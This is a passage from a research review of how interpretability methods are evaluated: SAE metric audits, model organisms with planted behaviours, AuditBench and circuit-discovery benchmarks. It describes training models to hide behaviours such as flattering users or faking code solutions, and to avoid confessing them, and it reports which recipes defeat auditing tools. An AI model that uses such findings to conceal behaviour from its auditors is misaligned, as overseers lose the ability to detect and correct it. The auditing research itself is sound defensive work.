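The ranking looks much more stable in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, where Matryoshka mostly kept its lead in latent quality as they varied the generator. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction for most architectures but slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs gain efficiency by merging features that often occur together.

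In the exception, standard L1 SAEs came out ahead on MCC when firing strengths varied widely. The greater variation also raised MCC and lowered F1 for every architecture. When a feature sometimes fires very strongly, its direction is easier to learn, but its weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference caused by overlapping features. A single change to the data can therefore make SAEs look better on one metric and worse on the other, even when the true features are known.

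Matryoshka therefore kept its lead through many changes to the data when the same team trained and scored the SAEs, but lost it on the original data when another team trained and scored them. This is only one comparison, and nobody has worked out which difference between the two teams' setups was responsible. Still, a SynthSAEBench ranking is an incomplete prediction about language models unless it specifies the width, the training procedure and the score.

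### Auditing the metrics used on real models

Checking whether any of these rankings transfers requires a trustworthy ranking on real models. Researchers usually use SAEBench for this, and Chanin ran three tests on six versions of its metrics. One of the six is a later version of sparse probing, which replaces the original five datasets with 113 collected by Kantamneni and colleagues.

The first test measures reseed noise, the variation in score when researchers evaluate the same SAE again with a different random seed. Chanin scored one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with each metric. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, then

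smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The formula includes √2 because both scores in a comparison are noisy, and 2.78 is the usual 95% cut-off when *s* is estimated from only five runs. Two SAEs evaluated once each should differ by more than this amount before one is judged better. The formula covers only evaluation noise, because the SAE stays the same across runs.

Chanin also tracked the scores during training, assuming that SAEs should score better the longer they train. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points.

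The last test compares each metric with the ground truth. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of the metrics. In the sparse probing version, for example, a probe predicts from a few latents whether a particular feature is firing. Mixed tasks combine a common feature, which the SAE probably has a latent for, with a rarer one that it probably doesn't. Chanin couldn't test two of the metrics this way because they need real language.

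The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the rank correlation with MCC. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) and SCR (spurious correlation removal) both depend on how many latents the researcher deletes, and the standard number is 10.

| Metric | Score on one SAE | Smallest reliable gap | Change during training | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 | Rises | +0.65 (4 latents), +0.82 (16 latents), on mixed tasks |
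| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Rises | Not testable |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | Rises | Not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for two of four SAEs | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | Falls for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | About 0.04 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | Falls for all four | +0.60 |

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. The case against SCR is strong because, at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and firings. The case against TPP at its standard setting is also clear, since the smallest reliable gap is larger than the score itself.

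With 10 latents deleted, TPP rises during training but has no relation to MCC. With 500 deleted, it is related to MCC but falls during training. This may be because the artificial version of TPP doesn't behave like the real one. Alternatively, longer training may make SAEs worse in some respects, in which case a falling score could be correct. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect with natural-language autoencoders.

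Sparse probing does best, but with two qualifications. The 35 SAEs differ in sparsity as well as architecture, so a high correlation across all of them doesn't show that the metric ranks the five architectures correctly at the same sparsity. Also, on tasks involving one common feature, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so those scores can't show which SAE is best.

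Sparse probing also depends only on when latents fire, not on their directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction, the original probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. It is odd, then, that sparse probing tracks MCC, which depends entirely on directions, better than it tracks F1. Presumably SAEs that learn good directions usually also learn to fire at the right times. If a new architecture got only one of these right, sparse probing might no longer track MCC.

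Chanin then repeated the comparison with the ground truth on three variants of the generator. SCR's correlation with MCC was +0.90 when firing strengths varied 2.5 times as much as usual, but −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. That difference is weak evidence that SCR depends on the data, because each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and the correlation for sparse probing varied just as much, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an unusual relationship between sparsity and MCC in that variant, and doesn't count it against probing. The contrast is clearer with a perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones added to each group. Probing's correlation is then at least +0.68 in every variant, while SCR's drops to +0.13 in one. The evidence still favours probing, but less decisively than SCR's drop from +0.90 to −0.10 suggests.

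### How far real-model metrics agree

Metrics that all measure the quality of an SAE should rank SAEs in roughly the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44 for the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many groups of latents had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. The average correlation for these was +0.08, so one metric's ranking was almost useless for predicting another's. The correlation was −0.4 even between the one-latent and ten-latent versions of sparse probing.

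Comparing these similar SAEs is closer to what researchers usually face, which is deciding whether a modest change to an architecture helped. Chanin trained each of the four designs three times and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the design. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the designs. Four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error, two were forms of sparse probing with the 113 datasets, and one was part of RAVEL.

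The best version of probing also depends on the test. On synthetic data, the correlation with the truth on mixed tasks was highest with 16 latents. But on Gemma, when probing used 16 latents and 113 datasets, a different design ranked first in each of the three training runs. The versions that clearly separated the designs used one or five latents. Three random picks from four designs would all differ about 38% of the time, so this doesn't prove that the 16-latent version is useless. Still, its good result on synthetic data can't be assumed to apply to the comparisons researchers care about.

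Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure, giving the same order in all three runs, but it was a poor guide to latent quality on both synthetic benchmarks. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, on cached activations with limited compute, reconstruction can seem to have settled even though the directions learned by SAEs trained from different seeds match barely more than random directions would.

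### SAEs that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues approached the same problem by damaging SAEs on purpose. If real-model metrics detect genuine features, an SAE that could not learn them properly should do much worse. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- In the frozen-decoder version, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and the SAE learns only when to use each one.
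- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights largely determine which inputs activate a latent, and the SAE learns the thresholds and directions.
- In the soft-frozen version, directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, on a middle layer of Gemma.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
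|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the best restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. The restricted SAEs match trained ones, as Korznikov and colleagues claim, only if one picks the best of the three for each metric. The frozen decoder comes close on one-latent probing but falls well behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen SAE does the reverse. Across both models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The metrics therefore do distinguish restricted SAEs from fully trained ones, though often by a small margin.

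The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular feature. A latent can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction and still reach about 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to make it useful. They partly answer this objection by testing a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with the feature. Under that limit, the causal editing score fell only slightly, to 0.681, and the one-latent probing score to 0.637.

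The small margins make it very hard to rank architectures. On one-latent probing, fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ by 0.017, while a JumpReLU SAE with random directions is within 0.002 of a fully trained one. If replacing all the learned directions with random ones barely changes the score, a similar gap between two architectures is weak evidence about which has learned better features. Heap and colleagues found a related problem when they randomised the language model instead of the SAE.

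### What a poor yardstick does to a test of transfer

Korznikov and colleagues come close to testing transfer. After TopK won on their synthetic data, they trained TopK SAEs on Gemma and found that restricted versions did nearly as well as the full one. They conclude that TopK's advantage "does not transfer to real LLM activations" and is an artefact of the simplified data. But this experiment compares TopK only with restricted versions of itself, not with BatchTopK or Matryoshka. It also relies on metrics that they themselves argue can't show whether an SAE has learned the right features. TopK might therefore have recovered far more of Gemma's features than the other methods would, without these metrics detecting the difference.

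A standard formula from statistics shows how noise can hide transfer. The reliability R of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the methods. If the noise in the two settings is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R(synthetic) × R(real))

Reliability on SynthSAEBench is close to 1, because F1 barely changes between training runs. For the four similar Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, differences in design accounted for 27% of the variation in one-latent probing scores with 113 datasets and 9% of the variation in SCR scores at the standard setting. These shares only roughly approximate reliability, but if they are about right, a synthetic ranking that transferred perfectly would correlate on average at about 0.52 with probing and 0.30 with SCR. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.30 could easily conclude that the ranking had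 failed to transfer.

Training more SAEs and averaging their scores would make the results more reliable but take more compute. Each of Chanin's SAEs for the similar designs took about three hours on a high-end GPU, and each of the longer runs took about 12. Unreliable scores matter less when the SAEs are very different. The differences in probing score between the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. Researchers could therefore test whether a large synthetic lead, such as Matryoshka's over BatchTopK, also appears in probing on real models. Testing the small improvements that make up most work on SAE architectures would take many more runs.

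Averaging doesn't correct a metric that consistently measures the wrong thing, and such a metric could even make transfer look better than it is. If a synthetic benchmark and a real-model metric both give higher scores to SAEs with good reconstruction, they will agree about which SAE is best even if neither is very informative about the features. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the synthetic benchmark, the real-model metric or both could be wrong. The existing evidence therefore can't establish whether SynthSAEBench rankings transfer to language models.

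### Checking real-model metrics on synthetic data

To deal with unreliable metrics, Chanin proposes checking them against SAEs of known quality, which means using SynthSAEBench. This is a sensible way to find bad metrics, but the reasoning becomes circular if researchers then use the metrics that pass as evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles a real model. Passing means that a metric agrees with SynthSAEBench's definition of a good SAE. If real features behave differently, perhaps because some of them aren't single directions, the benchmark and the metric could agree because both are wrong in the same way.

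The tests of reseed noise and change during training don't have this problem, since Chanin ran them on SAEs for real language models. They can show that a metric is noisy or suspicious, but not that it measures the right thing. For example, a metric that gave every SAE the same score would have no reseed noise. Only the comparison with known features could provide evidence that a metric measures the right thing, and Chanin accepts that even a metric that passes every check might give wrong results on language models.

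The audit also suggests that the generator's settings affect which metrics pass. As a control, Chanin tested sparse probing on features so rare that the SAE probably had no latent for them. On these tasks, a good metric should have little relation to SAE quality. The correlation with MCC was +0.23 in the standard version of SynthSAEBench, but it rose to +0.73 when features fired 1.5 times as often, apparently because other latents could then stand in for the missing ones. Whether the best available metric passes this check therefore depends on how often features fire, which nobody knows how to measure in a real model.

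## Whether the way a behaviour is planted decides how well methods find it

Model organisms are real language models, so nobody has to guess how many features they should contain or how much those features should overlap, as one must when generating artificial activations. But builders still have to choose a training recipe, meaning the data, objective and procedure they use to plant the behaviour. That choice can affect test results, just as the generator's settings can with artificial activations.

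### How builders plant a behaviour

Suppose researchers want a model that favours Italian food whenever a conversation turns to cooking. They have several options:

- They can finetune the model on demonstrations, which are chats where an assistant recommends Italian dishes. This makes every word of the assistant's replies more likely.
- They can have another language model write synthetic documents, such as articles and advertisements with the preference woven in, and finetune on those as ordinary text.
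- They can use preference pairs. Each pair has two replies to the same prompt, only one of which recommends Italian food, and training makes the model favour that one.
- They can use distillation. A model that already has the behaviour (the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and a fresh model (the student) trains on the answers.

The usual method for preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

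loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to reply *y*, π₀(y) is that probability before training, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training. If the two replies differ only in the mention of Italian food, much of what they share cancels out, so training should concentrate on the difference. Training on demonstrations, by contrast, also teaches the model the style of the whole reply.

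Builders can mix unrelated chats or web text into any of these datasets. They usually start from a fully trained model, but if its training data is public, they can instead add the behaviour to that data and repeat part of the original training.

### The traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found detectable traces of the planted behaviour in many model organisms, even on text unrelated to it. They studied 33 organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included Taboo models and models trained to give bad medical or financial advice.

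For each organism, they ran 10,000 random web texts through the finetuned model and the original, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after finetuning − hⱼ before finetuning)

Here hⱼ is the activation at token *j* in the middle layer. They turned δ into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model while it processes a simple prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Depending on the model and the type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the finetuning data. Steering with δ also revealed the topic of that data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

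GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had learned. With the Patchscope and steering results, plus five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad aim of the finetuning for 91% of organisms. Without those results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think that the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can predict all of them slightly better by representing "cake baking" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the trace by replacing the part of the finetuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

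h′ = P h(before) + (I − P) h(after), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Removing the trace made all three models tested worse at predicting the finetuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. For the third, a small Gemma model, removing the trace had about the same effect on web text prediction as removing an unrelated direction.

This makes the test too easy, because a method can succeed by detecting a topic that is always present, without finding when or how the model misbehaves. Behaviours that arise in normal development come from much more varied training, and Minder and colleagues found that broad finetuning for chat left little or no such trace. The trace from narrow finetuning was so strong that GPT-5 did just as well when the comparison model was the version before chat training, although δ then also included everything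 chat training had changed.

Mixing unrelated web text into the false-fact documents greatly reduced the trace, even at one unrelated text for every ten documents. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well after mixing, so the trace may have been harder to read partly because the behaviour was weaker.

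### AuditBench

Models that admit to their behaviour when asked also make a test too easy, which is why the agents without activation results did very well on the Taboo models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training their models not to confess. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour once with demonstrations and once with synthetic documents.

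The models learned not to confess from conversations in which a model had admitted its behaviour, with the replies rewritten to remove the admission. Some models trained only on the rewritten replies. Others trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and these models confessed less. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

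The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another language model to write up to 100 varied prompts and collected the tested model's replies, without looking inside it. In the most successful version, the tested model continued raw text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, the technique gave no benefit, partly because the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs.

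Tools that use the model's activations helped less. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the best of these, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false admissions of misbehaviour, which the agent wasted time investigating.

A tool can find a useful clue and still score poorly if the agent doesn't follow it up. For the model that faked programming solutions, SAE latents pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The tools might rank differently with a more capable investigator.

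The training recipe had a large effect. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents and were trained only on rewritten confessions, compared with 22.2% on models that learned it from demonstrations and were trained with KTO. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't adjust training to make the behaviour equally strong across recipes, so part of this gap may be because some models showed their behaviour less often.

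### Sixty-one organisms with matched behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues removed most of that ambiguity by matching their organisms on how often each showed the behaviour. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

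They used seven training recipes. Six trained the model on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they call integrated DPO, repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo's original development with the behaviour worked into less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs. Including repeated training runs and versions trained on an alternative dataset, they made 61 model organisms.

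The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until all recipes for a behaviour produced it at a similar rate on relevant prompts. On OLMo, the rates were about 23–31% for the cake facts, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The behaviours rarely appeared on unrelated prompts. The researchers also checked that an investigator couldn't guess the behaviour from ordinary replies. The investigator often could guess it for the submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main comparison.

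They then tested four methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. They applied each method to the difference in activations between the organism and the original model. SAEs gave almost no usable signal, so they excluded them from the main results.

The table shows logit lens results for OLMo's final layer, where the Jacobian lens gives identical results. Each number is the percentage of the lens's predicted probability that went to words related to the planted behaviour.

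| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.5 |
| Preference pairs | 0 | 0.01 | 20.8 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | 16.2 |
| Demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.02 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.01 | Excluded |
| Documents | 2.4 | 0.02 | Excluded |

Many of the smallest values are probably noise, but some differences are large. The share for submarines is 20 times as high after training on demonstrations as after integrated DPO, although the integrated DPO model mentions submarines slightly more often (80.5% of relevant prompts, against 75.2%). The easiest recipe to read differs by behaviour: documents for the cake facts, mixed preference pairs for Italian food, and demonstrations for submarines. A benchmark with only one of these behaviours would give a misleading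 impression of which recipes are hard.

Integrated DPO ranked at or very near the bottom for oracles and steering, for every behaviour and on both base models. Otherwise, the ranking of the recipes changed with the behaviour and the interpretability method, and sometimes with the base model. Replacing the submarine training data with newly generated examples generally made the behaviour harder to read, although the models still showed it at a similar rate. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only for the cake facts, which most methods could hardly detect anyway.

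### Why mixing and distillation gave different results

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues, who found that a small amount of unrelated text reduced the trace.

One difference is that Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed models until they showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed ones. Part of the earlier drop in readability may have come from the behaviour being weaker. Weaker behaviour probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because two of the three models in the earlier experiment lost only a little of their belief in the false facts. The earlier experiment also tested mixing only with synthetic documents, and used far more of them.

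Distillation had a much clearer effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students on answers from teachers with a different base model, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up the teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. When models showed the behaviour at matched rates, activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms. The drop appeared for every behaviour on both base models and ranged from 5 to 55 percentage points.

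The oracles' accuracy also depended on how the teacher had been trained. They were right 28.9% of the time for students of teachers trained on demonstrations, 21.7% for documents, and only 5.6% for preference pairs. Distilling from a teacher trained on preference pairs takes far less computing power than repeating part of a model's original training, and it produced organisms at least as hard to read as integrated DPO did.

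The students and the much easier demonstration models both learned from example replies, so the training objective can't explain why the students were so hard to read. The content of the replies is a more likely reason. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that made the behaviour easy to detect, and that the students didn't pick up this style because they learned from their teachers' ordinary replies. The teachers also showed the behaviour only some of the time, whereas the demonstrations showed it every time. The study didn't test which of these differences was responsible.

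In all of these comparisons, the methods had access to the original model. When the oracles were given only the finetuned model's activations, their accuracy on the Italian food organisms was roughly the same for every recipe. Many frontier models have no obvious earlier version to compare with, so an auditor might see neither the high scores nor the large differences between recipes.

### How training can damage a model organism

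Two organisms can show the planted behaviour equally often and still differ greatly in other ways. In an early version of AuditBench, for example, some KTO models would finish their answer and then write an imaginary reply from the user. A check of the planted behaviour alone would have missed this. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

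Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that builders should look for such damage routinely. They compare each organism with its base model on general knowledge, using a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and on chat quality, using a set of graded conversations called MT-Bench. They also check whether δ reveals the finetuning goal, as Minder and colleagues did, and whether a language model can tell the organism's written reasoning from the base model's. If the judge is right a fraction *d* of the time, the score for reasoning is

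naturalness = 2(1 − d), with a maximum of 1

The score is 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 if the judge is always right.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of Pando's car-buying models, which had learned only to answer yes or no. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's, and the reasoning score was 0.467, meaning the judge could recognise the organism's reasoning about 77% of the time. They then planted the same rules again using DPO, which recovered much of what the models had lost.

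In Pando's original tests, the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. After retraining, it improved most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the models' scores on the checks explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. This suggests that the logit lens had done poorly partly because the models were damaged, but the correlation alone can't show whether it would now compete with the gradient methods, which had done better.

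Wang and colleagues found a stronger relationship in 19 of the OLMo organisms from the study by Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens score correlated with MMLU (+0.76), chat quality (+0.61) and the naturalness of the reasoning (+0.58). In other words, the more an organism resembled its base model, the easier its behaviour was to read with the logit lens. But these organisms have three different behaviours, and the submarine habit is far easier to read with the logit lens than the other two. If the submarine models were also less damaged, some of the correlation would come from the choice of behaviour.

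Results from a new set of organisms suggest the relationship isn't general. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as preferring low doses for Asian patients or diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis regardless of the evidence. They kept the 163 organisms that showed the intended bias often enough. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens showed more relevant words in organisms that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49). For the gender bias, it showed fewer relevant words in organisms that had kept more of their chat quality (a correlation of −0.40).

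The experiments also led to practical advice on training. DPO did less damage than finetuning on the biased answers directly, particularly to medical accuracy. The researchers could reduce the damage further by averaging the finetuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(finetuned)

For the organism they examined most closely, the age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as in the fully finetuned model, and fell below their threshold only at *q* = 0.6 or less. As *q* fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original model's levels.

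### Two ideas of realism

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic organisms are often harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that less damaged ones are easier to read with the logit lens. The two groups mean different things by realism, which is why their results seem to conflict.

Szablewski and colleagues judge realism by how the behaviour got into the model. Integrated DPO is realistic in their sense because the behaviour enters as a small part of a large, varied training set, much as an unwanted habit might in normal development. Wang and colleagues judge realism by the finished model, which should be as capable as its base model, write in the same way, and show no obvious sign of the finetuning when it processes unrelated text. An organism could meet either standard without meeting the other.

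The evidence also comes from different methods. Integrated DPO made behaviours hard to find mainly with oracles and steering, and the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food preference. Wang and colleagues' strongest results are for the logit lens. The results are consistent if a less damaged model is easier to read with one method but not with another.

Repairing organisms may not generally make interpretability methods work better, though. Integrated DPO preserves almost all of the original training data, so it presumably does little damage. Oracles still do badly on the resulting models, so something besides damage must be making the behaviour hard for them to find.

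Advice about mixing in unrelated data has the same problem. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible without losing the behaviour, because it weakens the trace in the activations. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons they ran. For instance, organisms trained on one chat dataset used bullet points far more often when solving maths problems. Wang and colleagues' medical organisms had almost no trace in the activations before mixing, so there was little to weaken. A builder whose organisms do have a strong trace may have to accept either the trace or less natural reasoning.

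### Whether the order of methods also changes

These studies clearly show that the training recipe affects how well a method scores, and that the recipes' order of difficulty isn't stable. The evidence is less direct on whether the recipe also changes how the methods rank against each other, which an auditor needs to know when choosing between them.

Szablewski and colleagues scored oracles by the percentage of correct identifications, steering on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by total probability, so the scores can't be compared directly across these methods. The lenses also had an advantage, because the judge who picked out relevant words knew the planted behaviour, while the investigators who used the oracles and steering had to guess it.

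Their results do show that recipes affect methods differently. If oracles do better on recipe A than on recipe B, and the logit lens does better on B than on A, then method and recipe interact, and rescaling the scores can't remove that interaction. It may still be too small to change which method comes first.

AuditBench gives better evidence because it scores every tool by the same agent's success rate. The table shows how much higher or lower that rate was, on average, when the agent had chat and one of five tools based on the model's activations than with chat alone.

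| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies only | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten replies only | Within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

An auditor would do better with one of these tools than with chat alone on the easiest models, but slightly worse on the KTO models. Each row covers 14 models with 16 runs per tool, so the success rate for chat alone has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and the small losses could be due to chance. The difference of more than 10 points between the top and bottom rows is less likely to be due to chance. It suggests that training against confession can change whether such tools are worth using, even when the behaviours are the same.

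Some comparisons were more stable. Steering towards honesty hurt performance on every type of model, and neither SAEs nor the logit lens helped much on any of them. These results are more reliable than a ranking from a single recipe, though all four recipes used the same base model and investigator.

In the medical organisms, the value of a tool changed with the planted behaviour. A judge graded every investigation from 1 to 5. All three tools that used activations improved the grades for the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the grades for the age bias by 0.21 points on average. In one case, the steered model made up a prescription for lithium, and the agent investigated a nonexistent bias about bipolar disorder without testing the patient's age.

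Even an average over several training recipes depends on how many models of each type the benchmark includes. On AuditBench, the best text-continuation tool succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, perhaps because it made them produce the kind of text they were trained on. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. If a tenth of the models had been trained on documents instead of half, its average would have been about 37%.

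## Whether results carry over when methods are tested on both planted and natural cases

Studies of training recipes compare planted behaviours with each other. To find out whether a ranking of methods holds on real models, researchers need to run the same methods on planted and natural cases, preferably on the same task. They have done this on a small scale for circuit discovery. The evidence is less direct for the tools that auditors use on larger models, because the test on natural behaviour also used a different task.

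### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues aim for more natural-looking networks than Tracr's. They assign each step of a Tracr-compiled program to particular components of an ordinary transformer, then train the transformer to carry out the steps in those components.

The training uses the same kind of swap as circuit discovery, giving one component its activations from a different input. It reduces three kinds of error:

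- If the component has an assigned step, the output should match what the program gives after the same swap.
- If the component has no assigned step, the swap should leave the output unchanged.
- Without a swap, the network should give the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the second requirement to an existing procedure. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output, so the answer key would have been wrong.

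The InterpBench benchmark contains 86 small networks. One of them performs indirect object identification, a task often studied in circuit research. Given "After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to", the network should continue with "Ann".

To check how realistic the networks with planted circuits were, the researchers removed the components that one circuit discovery method rejected, at a range of thresholds, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. But the planted circuits are unusually concentrated. In the indirect-object network, swapping a typical circuit component changes the answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, swapping a typical component of the circuit that researchers worked out by hand changes the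 answer about 1.4% of the time. GPT-2 may use more components for the task or have backup components.

Gupta and colleagues ranked five methods on 16 of the networks. They used AUC, treating connections in the circuit as the positive examples. The best was ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them one after another. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of each swap from gradients:

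estimated effect = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂v

Here *a* and *a′* are the sending component's outputs on the two inputs, *v* is the receiving component's input, and *m* measures how strongly the network's output favors the right answer. Plain EAP performed worst. A version called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts, did worse than ACDC but better than plain EAP.

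Plain EAP may have come last partly because of how these networks were trained. The researchers found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks made no errors. Such small gradients would hurt any method that relies on a single gradient, even one that works on real models.

### The same task in planted and real networks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit discovery on four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so they measured how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour:

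f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

N is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit swapped, and ∅ is the model with everything swapped. The measure *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer that would fit the second input. If f is 1, the circuit behaves like the whole model. Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1 to get the circuit-model distance. A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

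They also followed Gupta and colleagues' procedure to train a planted network for indirect object identification. This comes closest to a direct test of transfer, because ten methods have scores on the same task in both the planted network and at least two real models.

In the results table, the labels "counterfactual", "mean" and "optimal" describe what replaces a removed activation: its value on a different input, its average value, or a learned vector meant to do little damage. Node attribution assigns scores to components instead of connections. Information flow routes are identified by how closely a component's output resembles the next component's input, without any intervention.

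| Method | Planted (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
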